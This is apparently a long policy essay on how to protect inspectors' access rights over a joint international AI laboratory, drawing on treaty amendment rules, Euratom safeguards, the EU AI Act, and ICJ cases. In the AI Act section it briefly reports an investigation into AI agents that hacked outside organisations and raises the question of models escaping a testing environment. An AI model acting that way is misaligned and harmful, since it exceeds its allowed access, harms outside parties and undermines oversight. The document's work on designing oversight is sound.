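| CERN Convention, Article X | Council recommendation | All | 1 |
| ITER Agreement, Article 28 | Unanimous Council | All | 1 |
| Rome Statute, Article 121 | Consensus or two-thirds | Seven-eighths | 2 |
| Rome Statute, Article 122 | Consensus or two-thirds | None | 5 |

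The Rome Statute's easier amendment procedure would put a safety body's access rights at risk. Access for an internal unit looks like an institutional matter, so a negotiator could add it to the list of provisions covered by that procedure with few people noticing. Blocking a change to the right would then take five states out of twelve, instead of the two needed under the main procedure.

Another procedure in the current text of the International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute* would be hard for a joint laboratory to copy. Amendments to the articles on the court's crimes apply only to the states that accept them. A court can treat one country's nationals differently from another's, but the laboratory has one set of models, and its inspectors cannot examine them on behalf of only some members.

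The Rome Statute also lets a state leave with immediate effect if an ordinary amendment takes effect without its acceptance. If an AI laboratory's treaty had a similar clause, a government that joined because it trusted the inspectors could help protect their access rights by threatening to take its money and chips elsewhere if the other members repealed them.

The ITER Agreement sets out an access right in the treaty itself. Every two years, the ITER Council appoints an independent Management Assessor, who reports only to the Council and must have "full access to personnel, books and records" that the assessor considers appropriate. Deleting those words would require a unanimous Council and ratification by every party, including the United States, Russia and China. However, the assessor examines how well the organisation is managed, not the safety of its reactor. The Council also decides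 the scope of each assessment, so it can narrow the assessor's work without amending the treaty.

### The IAEA amendment of 1999

On 1 October 1999 the IAEA's General Conference, in which every member has a vote, approved an amendment to expand the Board of Governors from 35 to 43 seats so that more countries could take a turn. IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (1999) records that Japan proposed the amendment and Slovenia proposed changes to it. Malta accepted it before the end of the year, but more than 25 years later it is still not in force.

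Acceptances came quickly at first. The dated list in IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) shows 41 by the end of 2004, another 19 over the next ten years and 8 more by June 2025, for a total of 68 out of the 120 needed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* lists two more, Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026. At the pace of the past decade, the remaining 50 would take more than 50 years.

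The number of acceptances required also rises as the agency grows, because it is two-thirds of the current membership. Every three countries that join add two to it. The United States, Russia, China and India have not accepted the amendment, although the United States is the government with which other states deposit their acceptances. At this stage, a government can oppose an amendment by not sending its acceptance, and failing to send one for lack of time has the same effect.

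Even 120 acceptances would not be enough, because the Board and the General Conference must also each approve a list that assigns every member state to a geographical area. Each vote needs 90 per cent of those present and voting. The Board still had 35 members in June 2026, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026), so four governors could defeat the list. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advocates for Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States* (2023) reported that 17 members belonged to no regional group. Agreeing on areas for all 17 that both bodies would approve would take a long, separate negotiation.

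This amendment redistributes power, but that may not fully explain why it stalled. The General Conference approved a second amendment on the same day, to replace annual budgets with two-year ones, and an IAEA web page stored in 2024 lists both as not in force. Members had, however, already amended the Statute in 1963, 1973 and 1989, according to an IAEA leaflet. All three changes concerned the same article on the Board.

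The Rome Statute has a similar case. Article 124 lets a new party exempt its nationals from the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years. The parties adopted an amendment to that article in November 2015. The United Nations' *Amendment to article 124 of the Rome Statute* lists 27 acceptances, about a quarter of the number required.

If the IAEA's members had voted in 1999 to take a treaty right away from inspectors, or to give them a new one, the change would probably still not be in force today.

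A twelve-member laboratory should be able to amend its treaty faster than this, since fewer governments have to accept the change. CERN is a closer guide. Its Council recommended amendments to the convention in December 1967, and they entered into force on 17 January 1971, when every member had accepted them. Amendments to the annexed Financial Protocol, which the Council can change by a two-thirds vote, took effect on the same day, only 26 days after the Council adopted them. The Council probably timed them to match, but the dates still give a rough idea of how much longer a treaty change takes. Three years would be a long time for a safety body to wait for access to a new kind of AI system.

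### Do protected agencies live longer?

Amendment thresholds plainly preserve texts, but it is less clear whether they preserve the institutions those texts describe. The largest samples come from national agencies, and American agencies disappear more often than their reputation suggests. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, the political scientist David Lewis found that 251 of the 426 agencies he counted as set up by the United States since 1946, or 59 per cent, no longer existed by 1997.

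Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, compared 425 US agencies from 1946 to 1995, some created by acts of Congress and others by executive action, such as a president's order. They found that those created by executive action were significantly less insulated from the president's control. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, examined agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that insulated ones lasted significantly longer.

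The two studies suggest that an agency created by statute is more likely to survive, but mainly because the statute tends to bring other protections. Lewis argues that a statute alone does not guarantee durability, because a new majority can pass a new law. His earlier research found that changes of party control sharply increase the rate at which agencies disappear.

He describes how Congress can protect an agency by writing detailed instructions into the law, exempting the agency from the president's power to reorganise, letting it bypass the president's budget review, giving its leaders fixed terms and requiring a balance of parties among them. Most of these protections have equivalents in a laboratory. For instance, a regulation could forbid the director to merge the safety body with another department, or let the body send its budget request straight to the council.

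Lewis argues that agencies the president cannot steer last longer because they tend to produce what Congress wants, so Congress has little reason to abolish them. A laboratory is closely comparable if its council plays the role of Congress and its director that of the president. A safety body that the director cannot control should then last longer, as long as the council finds its reports useful.

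The theory is less reassuring about a council that changes its mind. Lewis argues that the work of agencies insulated from both Congress and the president stays close to what the Congress that created them wanted, and therefore fairly close to what the present Congress wants. A laboratory's council might change its view of inspection much faster than Congress does, for example when a model turns out to have military uses.

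Congress chose which agencies to insulate, and it may have been more likely to insulate those it already intended to keep. If so, some of the extra years came from political support, and a drafter who copied the legal form without that support would not gain them.

A few quiet years would not prove that a safety body is secure. Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of termination does not simply fall with age, contrary to an old belief. They argue that politicians abolish an agency only after they have learned what it does. The council of an AI laboratory may not learn how disruptive inspection can be until the safety body first delays an important model.

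British evidence is useful because a government with a parliamentary majority can change the law easily, much as a united council can change its regulations. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, studied 723 British agencies that operated at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. Agencies that ministers had created to make regulatory promises believable were less likely than others to disappear in any given year. Agencies of two of the more formal legal types also lasted longer. Greasley and Hanretty had expected a change of governing party to affect the risk, but it made no difference.

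This suggests that an institution can outlast its founders even where the votes to abolish it are easy to find, perhaps because abolishing it would break a public promise. A safety body might gain some of this protection at any legal level if its laboratory presents it to the outside world as a guarantee. A management directive that nobody outside the laboratory has read would not provide this protection, because no promise has been made in public.

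### How long international organisations last

International organisations are a closer comparison for a joint laboratory, and many of them have ceased to exist too. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) cites a count by Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, who found that 218 of the 561 organisations created since 1815, or 39 per cent, no longer existed. Major organisations survive more often. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found that only 21 of them had ended over the same two centuries.

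Debre and Dijkstra tested whether design explains the difference. They took a stratified random sample of 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014 and recorded how flexible each founding treaty was, including its rules on amendment and withdrawal and the precision of its text. They found no effect of flexibility on survival, although they had expected flexible organisations to survive more often because these could adapt when circumstances changed. Only the size of the secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, helped explain which organisations died.

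The lack of an effect is mildly reassuring for the choice of legal level. If hard-to-amend treaties shortened organisations' lives, entrenching access could put the whole laboratory at risk. The study found no sign that such treaties shorten an organisation's life, or that they extend it. With 150 organisations, though, it could easily miss a small effect either way. It also measured flexibility across the whole treaty, whereas a laboratory could entrench one article on access and leave the rest easy to change.

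The result on staff numbers may not mean that a larger staff would protect the safety body, although 200 inspectors would be harder to abolish quietly than 10. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that powerful states may invest in the organisations they want to keep, so a large staff could be a sign of support rather than a cause of survival. A council that had turned against inspection could also keep all 200 inspectors but restrict what they see, and the body would still count as surviving in the study.

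When states dissolve an organisation, much of it often survives. Dijkstra and colleagues (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, examined 26 major organisations that states had terminated and found that legal arrangements or assets carried over to a successor in 21 cases. A laboratory's members could dissolve it and hand its model weights, which would be its most valuable assets, to a new organisation. Inspectors would then have no claim to examine the weights unless the members also wrote the access right into the new treaty.

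## How can a treaty right stay usable as the technology changes?

AI changes faster than treaties do, so a technical term in a founding treaty may be out of date before the last parliament has ratified it. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, for example, governments must report training runs above 10^22 operations. Suppose better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10^24 operations now would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years. If nobody had lowered the threshold by then, a developer could train it without telling the inspectors.

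Ordinary words can also become outdated. "Training run" describes training that begins and ends, but a model that keeps learning from its users has no final checkpoint to hand over. In the earlier example of the twelve-member laboratory, a treaty right to see "models and training runs" did not cover the activity logs of AI agents, and one member could block any change. A skeptic of treaty articles could reasonably conclude that access rights belong in council regulations, which the council can rewrite at its next meeting.

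Drafters in other fields have dealt with this by putting a broad right in the treaty and the lists, forms and deadlines in lower rules, much as the sample clauses at the start did. How well this works depends largely on who may change the details and how quickly they can do so.

### Access in the Euratom treaty

Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, has divided its rules in this way for more than sixty years. Its 1957 founding treaty requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to check that holders of nuclear material do not divert it from the uses they declared. Under Article 81 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Commission's inspectors "shall at all times have access to all places and data" and to everyone whose job involves the material, equipment or installations under supervision. The Commission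 must consult a member state before an inspector's first assignment there, and that consultation covers the inspector's later visits. National officials may accompany inspectors if they do not delay the inspection, and the Commission can get a court order if someone refuses entry.

The right extends only as far as the inspectors' task requires, and it excludes some material intended for defence. Within those limits the wording still works, because the word "data", which in 1957 applied mostly to a plant's paper records, now also covers a database.

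Article 79 of the treaty obliges operators to keep records that account for their nuclear material, but leaves the nature and extent of those records to a regulation. The Commission, which employs the inspectors, writes that regulation, and the Council of member governments must approve it. In an AI laboratory, the safety body would draft the equivalent regulation and the council would approve it, without the director's signature at any point. This would protect access better than letting management draft the rules for its own inspection.

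The treaty itself sets some procedures, such as the consultation before a first assignment, but Article 85 allows them to be updated without a treaty amendment. Where new circumstances require it, the Council can adapt these procedures by unanimous vote after consulting the European Parliament, but only on a proposal from the Commission. A government may request a change, which the Commission must examine but need not accept. Even if every government wanted weaker procedures, they could not use Article 85 unless the Commission, which employs the inspectors, proposed the change.

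A clause like this is somewhat risky because the line between a procedure and a right is not obvious. How an inspector proves her identity is clearly procedure, but it is less clear whether Article 85 could change "at all times" to "on five days' notice". A government lawyer would say that notice affects only timing, but an inspector would object that it affects what she finds. A laboratory that copied Article 85 could avoid this argument by listing the words that the clause cannot change.

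### The Euratom regulations from 1959 to 2025

The Commission has regulated operators' reports and records since 1959. Its 2005 regulation stayed in force for twenty years, but an evaluation completed in 2022 found that it had gradually become less effective, mostly because nuclear and information technology had changed. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) sets out the Commission's case for a replacement and lists subjects that the 2005 regulation handled poorly, including plant dismantling, underground disposal and new types of reactor.

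The replacement is the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025). Operators of large new plants must now send a preliminary declaration as soon as they have defined the main design options, while they can still adapt the design to allow for inspection. The complete technical description is due at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. Operators must report electronically. Inspectors who give a reason can get copies of operating records and, at larger plants, an up-to-date inventory list. According to a European Commission summary (2025), the regulation also has new templates for deep repositories and novel reactors and reduces the burden on users of small amounts of material.

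None of this required a change to Article 81. The article already gave inspectors a right of access to places and data, which covered deep repositories and electronic inventories. The regulation specified what operators must prepare for inspectors and when, and no national parliament had to ratify it.

The process was still slow. The Commission proposed the text in December 2023, the Council approved it in February 2025, and it took effect on 6 July 2025, about three years after the evaluation. The proposal would also have made companies report transfers of certain nuclear equipment and technology covered by agreements with other countries, but the final regulation covers only nuclear material. The inspectors' right of entry stayed the same, but they will have less information for deciding where to use it than the proposal would have given them.

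Euratom can adapt its rules faster for a single plant. For each large installation, the Commission issues the operator a decision after consulting it and the member state. The decision covers matters such as where to measure material, how to carry out surveillance and which changes to the plant need advance notice. An AI laboratory could have a similar access plan for each large model. The safety body would update the plan without waiting for a council meeting, for example when the model gained new tools.

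### Changing an annex by tacit acceptance

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, changes to some technical details take effect unless a state objects by a deadline, a procedure called tacit acceptance. An ordinary amendment is much harder. Under *Article XV*, a third of the parties must first support holding an amendment conference. A majority of all parties must then vote in favour with none against, and every state that voted yes must ratify.

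The shortcut covers changes to the convention's lists of chemicals and administrative or technical changes to most of its other annex provisions. Any party can propose a change to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention. The OPCW's Director-General has 60 days to evaluate the proposal, and its Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving it. If no party objects in the following 90 days, the recommendation stands. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the parties.

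An objection sends the proposal to the next conference of all the parties for a decision. A government that does nothing therefore lets the change through, whereas governments that have not acted on the IAEA's 1999 amendment have helped to block it.

The drafters excluded some subjects from the shortcut, including the part of the Verification Annex on challenge inspections of suspected sites and the definitions that relate exclusively to these inspections. That was a sensible precaution, because a right to inspect a "site" means little if a technical change can redefine the word. By contrast, the AI draft that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book lets a council majority approve new definitions for its article on inspections. The convention's exclusion does not cover definitions that routine inspections also use, so those can still be changed through the shortcut if the change counts as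 administrative or technical.

### Adding novichoks to the list

The lists stayed the same from 1997 until 2020. On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a novichok, a type of nerve agent not on any of the lists. Kelle (2022) reports in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that by April governments were asking the OPCW's secretariat to prepare a change, without fully appreciating that a member state had to request it formally. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands did so in October.

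| Step | Date | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Joint proposal | 16 October 2018 | 0 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 59 |
| Executive Council's recommendation | 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Russia's objection | 9 April 2019 | 175 |
| Adoption by the conference | 27 November 2019 | 407 |
| Entry into force | 7 June 2020 | 600 |

Russia had put forward a rival proposal, which the Executive Council rejected. Russia then objected to the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's. The conference adopted the joint proposal and a modified version of Russia's by consensus. If nobody had objected, the joint proposal could have taken effect around mid-October 2019, nearly eight months earlier.

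Inspection lagged a little further behind. The convention does not specify how soon a state must declare an existing facility that works with a newly listed chemical, so the secretariat worked out a deadline from the general rules. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) set it at 2 October 2020, almost four months after the new entries took effect.

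By then the list was incomplete. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that the new entries did not cover. The convention still prohibited the attack, because it bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not a list names it. The lists mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors visit routinely. Kelle argues that such gaps are an inherent limit of using lists to carry out a general ban.

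A laboratory that keeps a list of the systems open to inspection will have the same problem. Its treaty could specify that the list only gives examples, so that the access right also covers systems that fit no entry. It could also let the safety body propose additions. If the OPCW's secretariat had had that power in 2018, the process might have started about six months earlier.

### Iran and Code 3.1

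Iran's dispute with the IAEA shows how one side can try to abandon a detail while the main agreement remains in force. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA and settle practical matters in subsidiary arrangements. Code 3.1 of these arrangements sets when a state must give the agency design information about a new nuclear facility. The older version lets a state wait until about six months before nuclear material arrives. A stricter version, which Iran had accepted, requires the information as soon as the state decides to build.

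In March 2007 Iran suspended the stricter version and went back to the older one. The IAEA replied that Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement did not allow one side to change the code alone, and the UN Security Council later agreed. The question became urgent in September 2009, when it became public that Iran was building an enrichment plant near Qom. If the stricter code still applied, Iran should have declared the plant much earlier.

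Experts disagreed about whether the code was binding. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010), James Acton regarded subsidiary arrangements as binding, essentially contracts between the agency and the state, while Dan Joyner, an international lawyer, concluded that they may have no legal force. The IAEA's position seems stronger, since requiring both sides to agree to changes would be pointless if either could suspend the arrangement at will. Even so, the inspectors did not get the plant's design any sooner by having the better legal argument.

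The agency could at least cite Article 39. If a laboratory's notice rule is in a management directive, the director can lawfully withdraw it, and no higher text will require the safety body's agreement. Euratom covers early design information in a regulation, so an operator cannot return to an older deadline just by announcing it.

The timing of notice to inspectors is too important to leave entirely to regulations and directives. A team might decide on a training run months before it starts, and a safety body that learns of the decision at once can ask for changes to the plan. A founding treaty could require notice as soon as the team decides and leave the form of the notice to a directive.

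### The EU's essential-elements doctrine

Under EU law, the legislature can let the Commission or the Council add detail to a law later through lower rules, but the essential elements must stay in the law itself, known as the basic act.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this doctrine in Case C-355/10, decided in 2012. The Council had used an implementing measure, a lower rule for carrying out an existing law, to regulate patrols at the EU's sea borders, including their powers to stop ships and take the people on board to another country. The European Parliament challenged the measure, and the court annulled it. It held that the legislature had to decide on such powers itself because they required political choices between conflicting interests and could seriously affect people's fundamental rights.

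By the same reasoning, the founding treaty of an AI laboratory should settle whether the safety body may see the weights of every model, because that choice means weighing safety against secrecy and speed. A directive can set the file format in which the body receives them. The doctrine would also stop a council from using a regulation on "arrangements for access" to make every inspection depend on the director's consent.

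The doctrine could also work against the safety body, since the measure that the court annulled gave officials more power. If a similar doctrine applied to a treaty that granted access only to "models", a council regulation that let inspectors read staff messages might be invalid, because it would intrude on employees' privacy without a clear basis in the treaty. Drafters who want the safety body to have powers that affect people's rights, such as private interviews or access to messages, should therefore name those powers in the treaty.

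### Access to models under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act splits the rule in the same way for AI models. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models to check whether a company complies with the Act or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may request access through APIs, the interfaces by which other software sends prompts to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights. It requires the Commission to set out the detailed arrangements in implementing acts, under a procedure that involves a committee of member states.

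The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* of 20 July 2026 lists a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure among the things the Commission may request access to. Access may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees" of the company, and beyond. Each decision requesting access must specify the technical means and a deadline. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the company to learn which tests they ran.

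The list of access methods changed little after consultation. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft that already included weights and employee-level access. The draft also mentioned disabling and removing logging measures, while the final text mentions only disabling them.

Article 92 grants access to the model, and the weights are the main part of a model. A company might still argue that access to weights is an essential element that the Act itself should have mentioned, but that argument looks weak. The Act's broad 2024 wording has thus supported a much more specific list two years later, just as the word "data" in the Euratom Treaty supported access to electronic records.

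The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. The EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported on 24 November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents. The same issue reported that an open letter urged EU leaders to follow such requests with stronger steps, starting with evaluations. The power to demand access to a model therefore appears untested so far.

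Those incidents also exposed a limit in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which no implementing act can change. The definition leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating the two companies over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and that this raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. If it does not, the Commission's right to request weights does not extend to those models. An international laboratory that copied the definition would exclude most of its own work, since nearly everything it trained would be for research.

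Article 92 is also narrower than Euratom's Article 81 because it gives access to models but not to people. The Commission has a separate power to request information, but it could not use the implementing act to add a right to interview the engineers who trained a model.

The AI Act is easier to change than a founding treaty. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amendments that EU lawmakers adopted on 8 July 2026, only two years after the original. Lawmakers could fill the gap for research models with another amendment, but they could also narrow Article 92.

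### Can lower rules change fast enough?

Making a treaty's details flexible keeps it from becoming obsolete only if those details can be changed in time to matter. The cases so far are not very encouraging.

| Rule | Starting point | In force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendments to CERN's convention | Council recommendation, December 1967 | January 1971 | 37 months |
| Novichoks on the chemicals list | Joint proposal, October 2018 | June 2020 | 20 months |
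| Euratom safeguards regulation | Commission proposal, December 2023 | July 2025 | 18 months |
| Access arrangements under the AI Act | The Act, June 2024 | August 2026 | 26 months |

The comparison is rough, because the last row includes the time the Commission took to write its first draft, while the others start from a finished proposal. Still, the two updates to lower-level rules took about half as long as CERN's treaty amendment, and more than one generation of AI models could easily appear in 18 months. A laboratory with twelve members could probably act faster than the EU or the OPCW, but its council would still have to agree on a text.

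Individual decisions are much quicker. The Commission does not have to amend its implementing regulation when a company builds a new kind of model, because each request can specify the access needed for that model. A founding treaty could likewise let the safety body choose the form of access in each request. The council regulation would then cover only what should stay the same across requests, such as deadlines and security rules, and would need fewer updates.

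The treaty can also use technical terms without depending on them. The sample treaty clause at the start gave access to the laboratory's "models, training runs, records, places and staff". "Training runs" will probably be the first of these terms to go out of date. If the clause instead covered "all work of the organisation, including its models and training runs", the safety body would lose little access when the term became obsolete, because the general words before it would still apply.

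## Who decides what an access clause means, and who can enforce it?

General words such as "all work of the organisation" keep an access right from going out of date, but they leave more room for disagreement. Suppose the founding treaty gives the safety body access to "records", and the body asks for the chat messages a team exchanged during a training run. The director replies that a record is a document the laboratory has filed, and that it doesn't file chat messages. Few international organisations have a court that an internal unit can turn to, so the council will normally decide the question, or the director will if the council takes no interest.

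Courts have ruled against governing organs when the wording was clear, but overseers have more trouble getting a case to court. In November 2026 the EU's highest court held that the EU's data protection supervisor could not challenge a law that had undercut one of the supervisor's decisions.

### Each organ interprets its own powers first

In 1956 the United Nations sent an emergency force to the Middle East, and in 1960 it began a military operation in the Congo. The UN Charter makes members bear "the expenses of the Organization" in shares that the General Assembly sets. Some argued that this rule did not cover peace and security operations, which they regarded as the Security Council's business alone. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, for advice. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the judges found by nine votes to five that the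 costs were expenses of the organisation.

The judges reasoned that national legal systems often have a procedure for testing whether a government's act is valid, but the UN has none. Governments had considered giving the court the final say on what the Charter means, and decided against it. Therefore, the judges wrote, "each organ must, in the first place at least, determine its own jurisdiction". They added that if an action can reasonably be said to serve one of the organisation's stated purposes, the court presumes that the organisation had the power to take it.

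Both ideas would help a council that wanted to limit access. If it adopted a regulation defining "records" as filed documents, it could say the rule protects security, which would surely be among the laboratory's purposes. The regulation would then start with a presumption in its favour.

However, the presumption covers only what the organisation as a whole may do. The court treated the division of work between organs as a separate, internal matter. The judges also spent most of their opinion checking for themselves whether the Charter allowed the spending. An explicit access article in the treaty would give a court a text to check the council's reading against.

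By the same reasoning, if the treaty makes the safety body an organ with its own powers, it too can initially decide how far those powers go. The sample treaty clause at the start supports this, since it grants access to whatever the body "judges relevant to its work". The council and the safety body could then take opposite views on the chat messages, each with some legal basis, and the practical outcome would depend on who controls the passwords.

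### How practice can change what the words mean

The judges in 1962 relied heavily on what UN members had already done. Since 1947 the Assembly had set aside money each year for unforeseen costs of maintaining peace and security. Up to 1959 no member voted against this, except in three years when some objected to paying for Korean war decorations. A government that had accepted these budgets could not easily argue that such costs fell outside the Charter.

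Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rule for interpreting treaties. An interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter must also take account of later practice in applying the treaty if that practice establishes that the parties agree on its meaning.

In 2018 the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, adopted conclusions on the role of later practice in interpreting treaties. It accepted that an organisation's own practice may contribute to the interpretation of its founding treaty, and that a state's silence can count as agreement when the circumstances call for some reaction. But it presumed that states mean to interpret a treaty when they apply it, not to amend it, and it noted that states and courts have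 not generally recognised amendment by practice.

An unchallenged compromise could weaken a safety body's access rights. In the sample clauses at the start, the treaty allows access "at any time", but the regulation requires five working days' notice. Suppose inspectors give that notice for eight years and say so in reports that every member government receives. If a team then refuses an inspector same-day access, the director's lawyer can argue that the members have long agreed that "at any time" means "on reasonable notice".

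The safety body can reply that this reading changes the text, which practice normally cannot do. The reply is fairly strong for "at any time", which leaves little room for a waiting period, but weaker for "records", which can be read narrowly. Practice is therefore more likely to weaken vague terms than exact ones.

A single government can do a lot to prevent this, since the rule in Article 31 depends on agreement among the parties. If one of the twelve members states in writing that it regards the five-day wait as a breach, the others will struggle to show that all twelve agreed. A government can object only if it knows about the wait, so the treaty could let the safety body notify every member directly when someone refuses or delays access, without going through the director's office.

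Practice can also widen a right. If inspectors start reading chat messages in the laboratory's first month and no government objects, a later council will find it harder to argue that the treaty never covered those messages. Inspectors have a reason to use all their access early, even when they expect to find nothing, because a right they leave unused for ten years will seem narrower than its wording.

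### Liberia, Panama and the eight largest fleets

The clearest case of a treaty's wording prevailing over a governing organ comes from the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, now the International Maritime Organization. It had an Assembly of all its members and a smaller Maritime Safety Committee. Article 28(a) of its convention gave the committee fourteen members, elected by the Assembly from nations with "an important interest in maritime safety". It added that at least eight of the fourteen "shall be the largest ship-owning nations". The other seats were for nations with different interests in safety, such as those that supplied many crews, and for the major regions of the world.

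When the Assembly met in January 1959 to choose the first committee, the Secretary-General gave it a list of members ranked by registered tonnage. Liberia came third and Panama eighth. Together they had about 15 per cent of the world's active fleet, according to the American delegate. Many of these ships belonged to owners from other countries who used the Liberian or Panamanian flag as a "flag of convenience". The British delegate argued that the ships did not really belong to Liberia or Panama, and that neither country could contribute much to safety at sea.

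The Assembly adopted a British proposal to vote on the candidates one at a time, in the order of the list. Liberia lost by 14 votes to 11, with three abstentions, and Panama by 14 to 9, with five. The Assembly elected the countries in ninth and tenth place instead. Liberia then proposed asking the International Court of Justice whether the election was lawful, and the Assembly agreed.

The International Court of Justice's *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960) takes in turn the three main arguments made by governments that defended the vote. One was that the word "elected" implies a free choice. The court answered that a word gets its meaning from its context, and that "shall be" in the same sentence was mandatory. The record of the negotiations also gave little reason to put weight on "elected". Every earlier draft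 had used "selected", and "elected" replaced it in the last few days of the negotiations, in March 1948, apparently without discussion.

They also treated "an important interest in maritime safety" as a separate test, which the Assembly could apply as it saw fit. The court held that for the eight largest ship-owning nations, the size of the fleet was itself the important interest. If the Assembly could exclude a nation with a large fleet by deciding that it lacked interest, most of the article would be superfluous. Early drafts had reserved nine of twelve seats for the largest ship-owning nations. India wanted more room for other countries, and the negotiators settled on at least eight of fourteen, but they kept the principle that the largest should predominate.

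Finally, the British and Dutch governments maintained that "ship-owning nations" had no technical meaning, so the Assembly could look beyond registered tonnage. The court replied that "largest" requires a measure, and that registered tonnage was practical and certain, whereas nobody could easily trace the nationality of every shareholder in every ship. The Assembly's own conduct supported this. It had used registered tonnage when electing Japan and Italy to another organ, and only four days after the vote on the committee it had based members' contributions mainly on the same figures, which meant Liberia had to pay as a large ship-owning nation even though the Assembly denied that it was one.

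The court concluded, by nine votes to five, that the organisation had not set up the committee in accordance with the convention. The court's President, Helge Klaestad, dissented, reading the article as requiring a country to have both a large fleet and an important interest in safety.

The majority held the Assembly to the text, even though the states that wanted to keep flags of convenience off a safety committee may well have been right about safety. A council that restricts inspectors will often have a respectable reason too, such as protecting model weights from spies. The 1960 opinion suggests that a good reason does not justify reading an access clause in a way that its words exclude.

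The result probably depended on the wording being easy to check, since anyone with the list could find the eight largest fleets. If the article had required only "an important interest in maritime safety", Liberia would have had a much weaker case. In an access clause, "every model" is similarly specific, because a judge can check whether the safety body has seen each one. The phrase "sufficient access" in the initiative that Finland's president published is closer to "an important interest", and a court would be more inclined to let the organ in charge decide what it means.

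The case reached the court only because the Assembly agreed to send it. The convention allowed the organisation to refer legal questions to the court, but Liberia could not do so alone. A council that had shut its inspectors out might see no reason to ask the court whether that was allowed. The opinion came almost 17 months after the election, long enough for a laboratory to start and finish several training runs.

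### Setting a higher threshold for interpretations

A founding treaty can set rules for how the council interprets it. Article IX:2 of the agreement that set up the World Trade Organization gives two organs representing all the members the exclusive authority to adopt interpretations of the agreement. An interpretation requires a three-quarters majority of the members, and the organs may not use this power in a way that would undermine the rules on amendment.

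In a laboratory with twelve members, a three-quarters majority is nine votes, so four members could block an interpretation. Adopting an interpretation is harder than passing an ordinary regulation but much easier than passing an amendment that all twelve must ratify. Without the ban on using interpretations to bypass amendment, nine members who wanted to limit inspection could skip ratification and interpret "access at any time" as "access once a year".

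If the council alone may interpret the treaty, it also decides whether its own interpretation is an unlawful amendment, and nine governments that have just voted for an interpretation are unlikely to rule against it. A laboratory that copied the WTO clause should therefore let a tribunal review interpretations that reduce access.

A high threshold can also leave a question unanswered. If eight of the twelve members think that chat messages are records, they are one vote short of a binding interpretation, and the director's narrow reading stays in place. The drafters could instead provide that the safety body's reading applies until the council adopts another. The director would then need nine votes to keep the messages from the safety body.

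### The European Central Bank's treaty independence

An inspected organ may have treaty rights of its own. The European Central Bank (ECB) relied on its treaty guarantee of independence in a dispute with OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. OLAF is part of the European Commission, and a 1999 regulation let it investigate inside EU institutions and bodies. In October 1999 the ECB adopted its own decision on fraud prevention. Agence Europe's *ECB and EIB decision to go it alone to combat fraud* (2003) explains that the ECB and the European Investment Bank had both reserved internal inquiries for their own services.

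The Commission went to court in January 2000 and won, although the ECB seemed to have the better source of law because a treaty ranks above a regulation. *The Court annuls decisions of the European Central Bank* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2003) announced on 10 July 2003 that the judges had annulled both banks' decisions and that the OLAF regulation applied to both. In Case C-11/00, the Court reasoned that the treaty protected the ECB from political pressure so that it could carry out its own tasks, such as setting interest rates. That protection did not separate the bank from the EU or exempt it from every EU law, and the bank had not shown how fraud inquiries would stop it from doing those tasks independently. It also mattered that OLAF had guarantees of independence from the Commission in its investigations.

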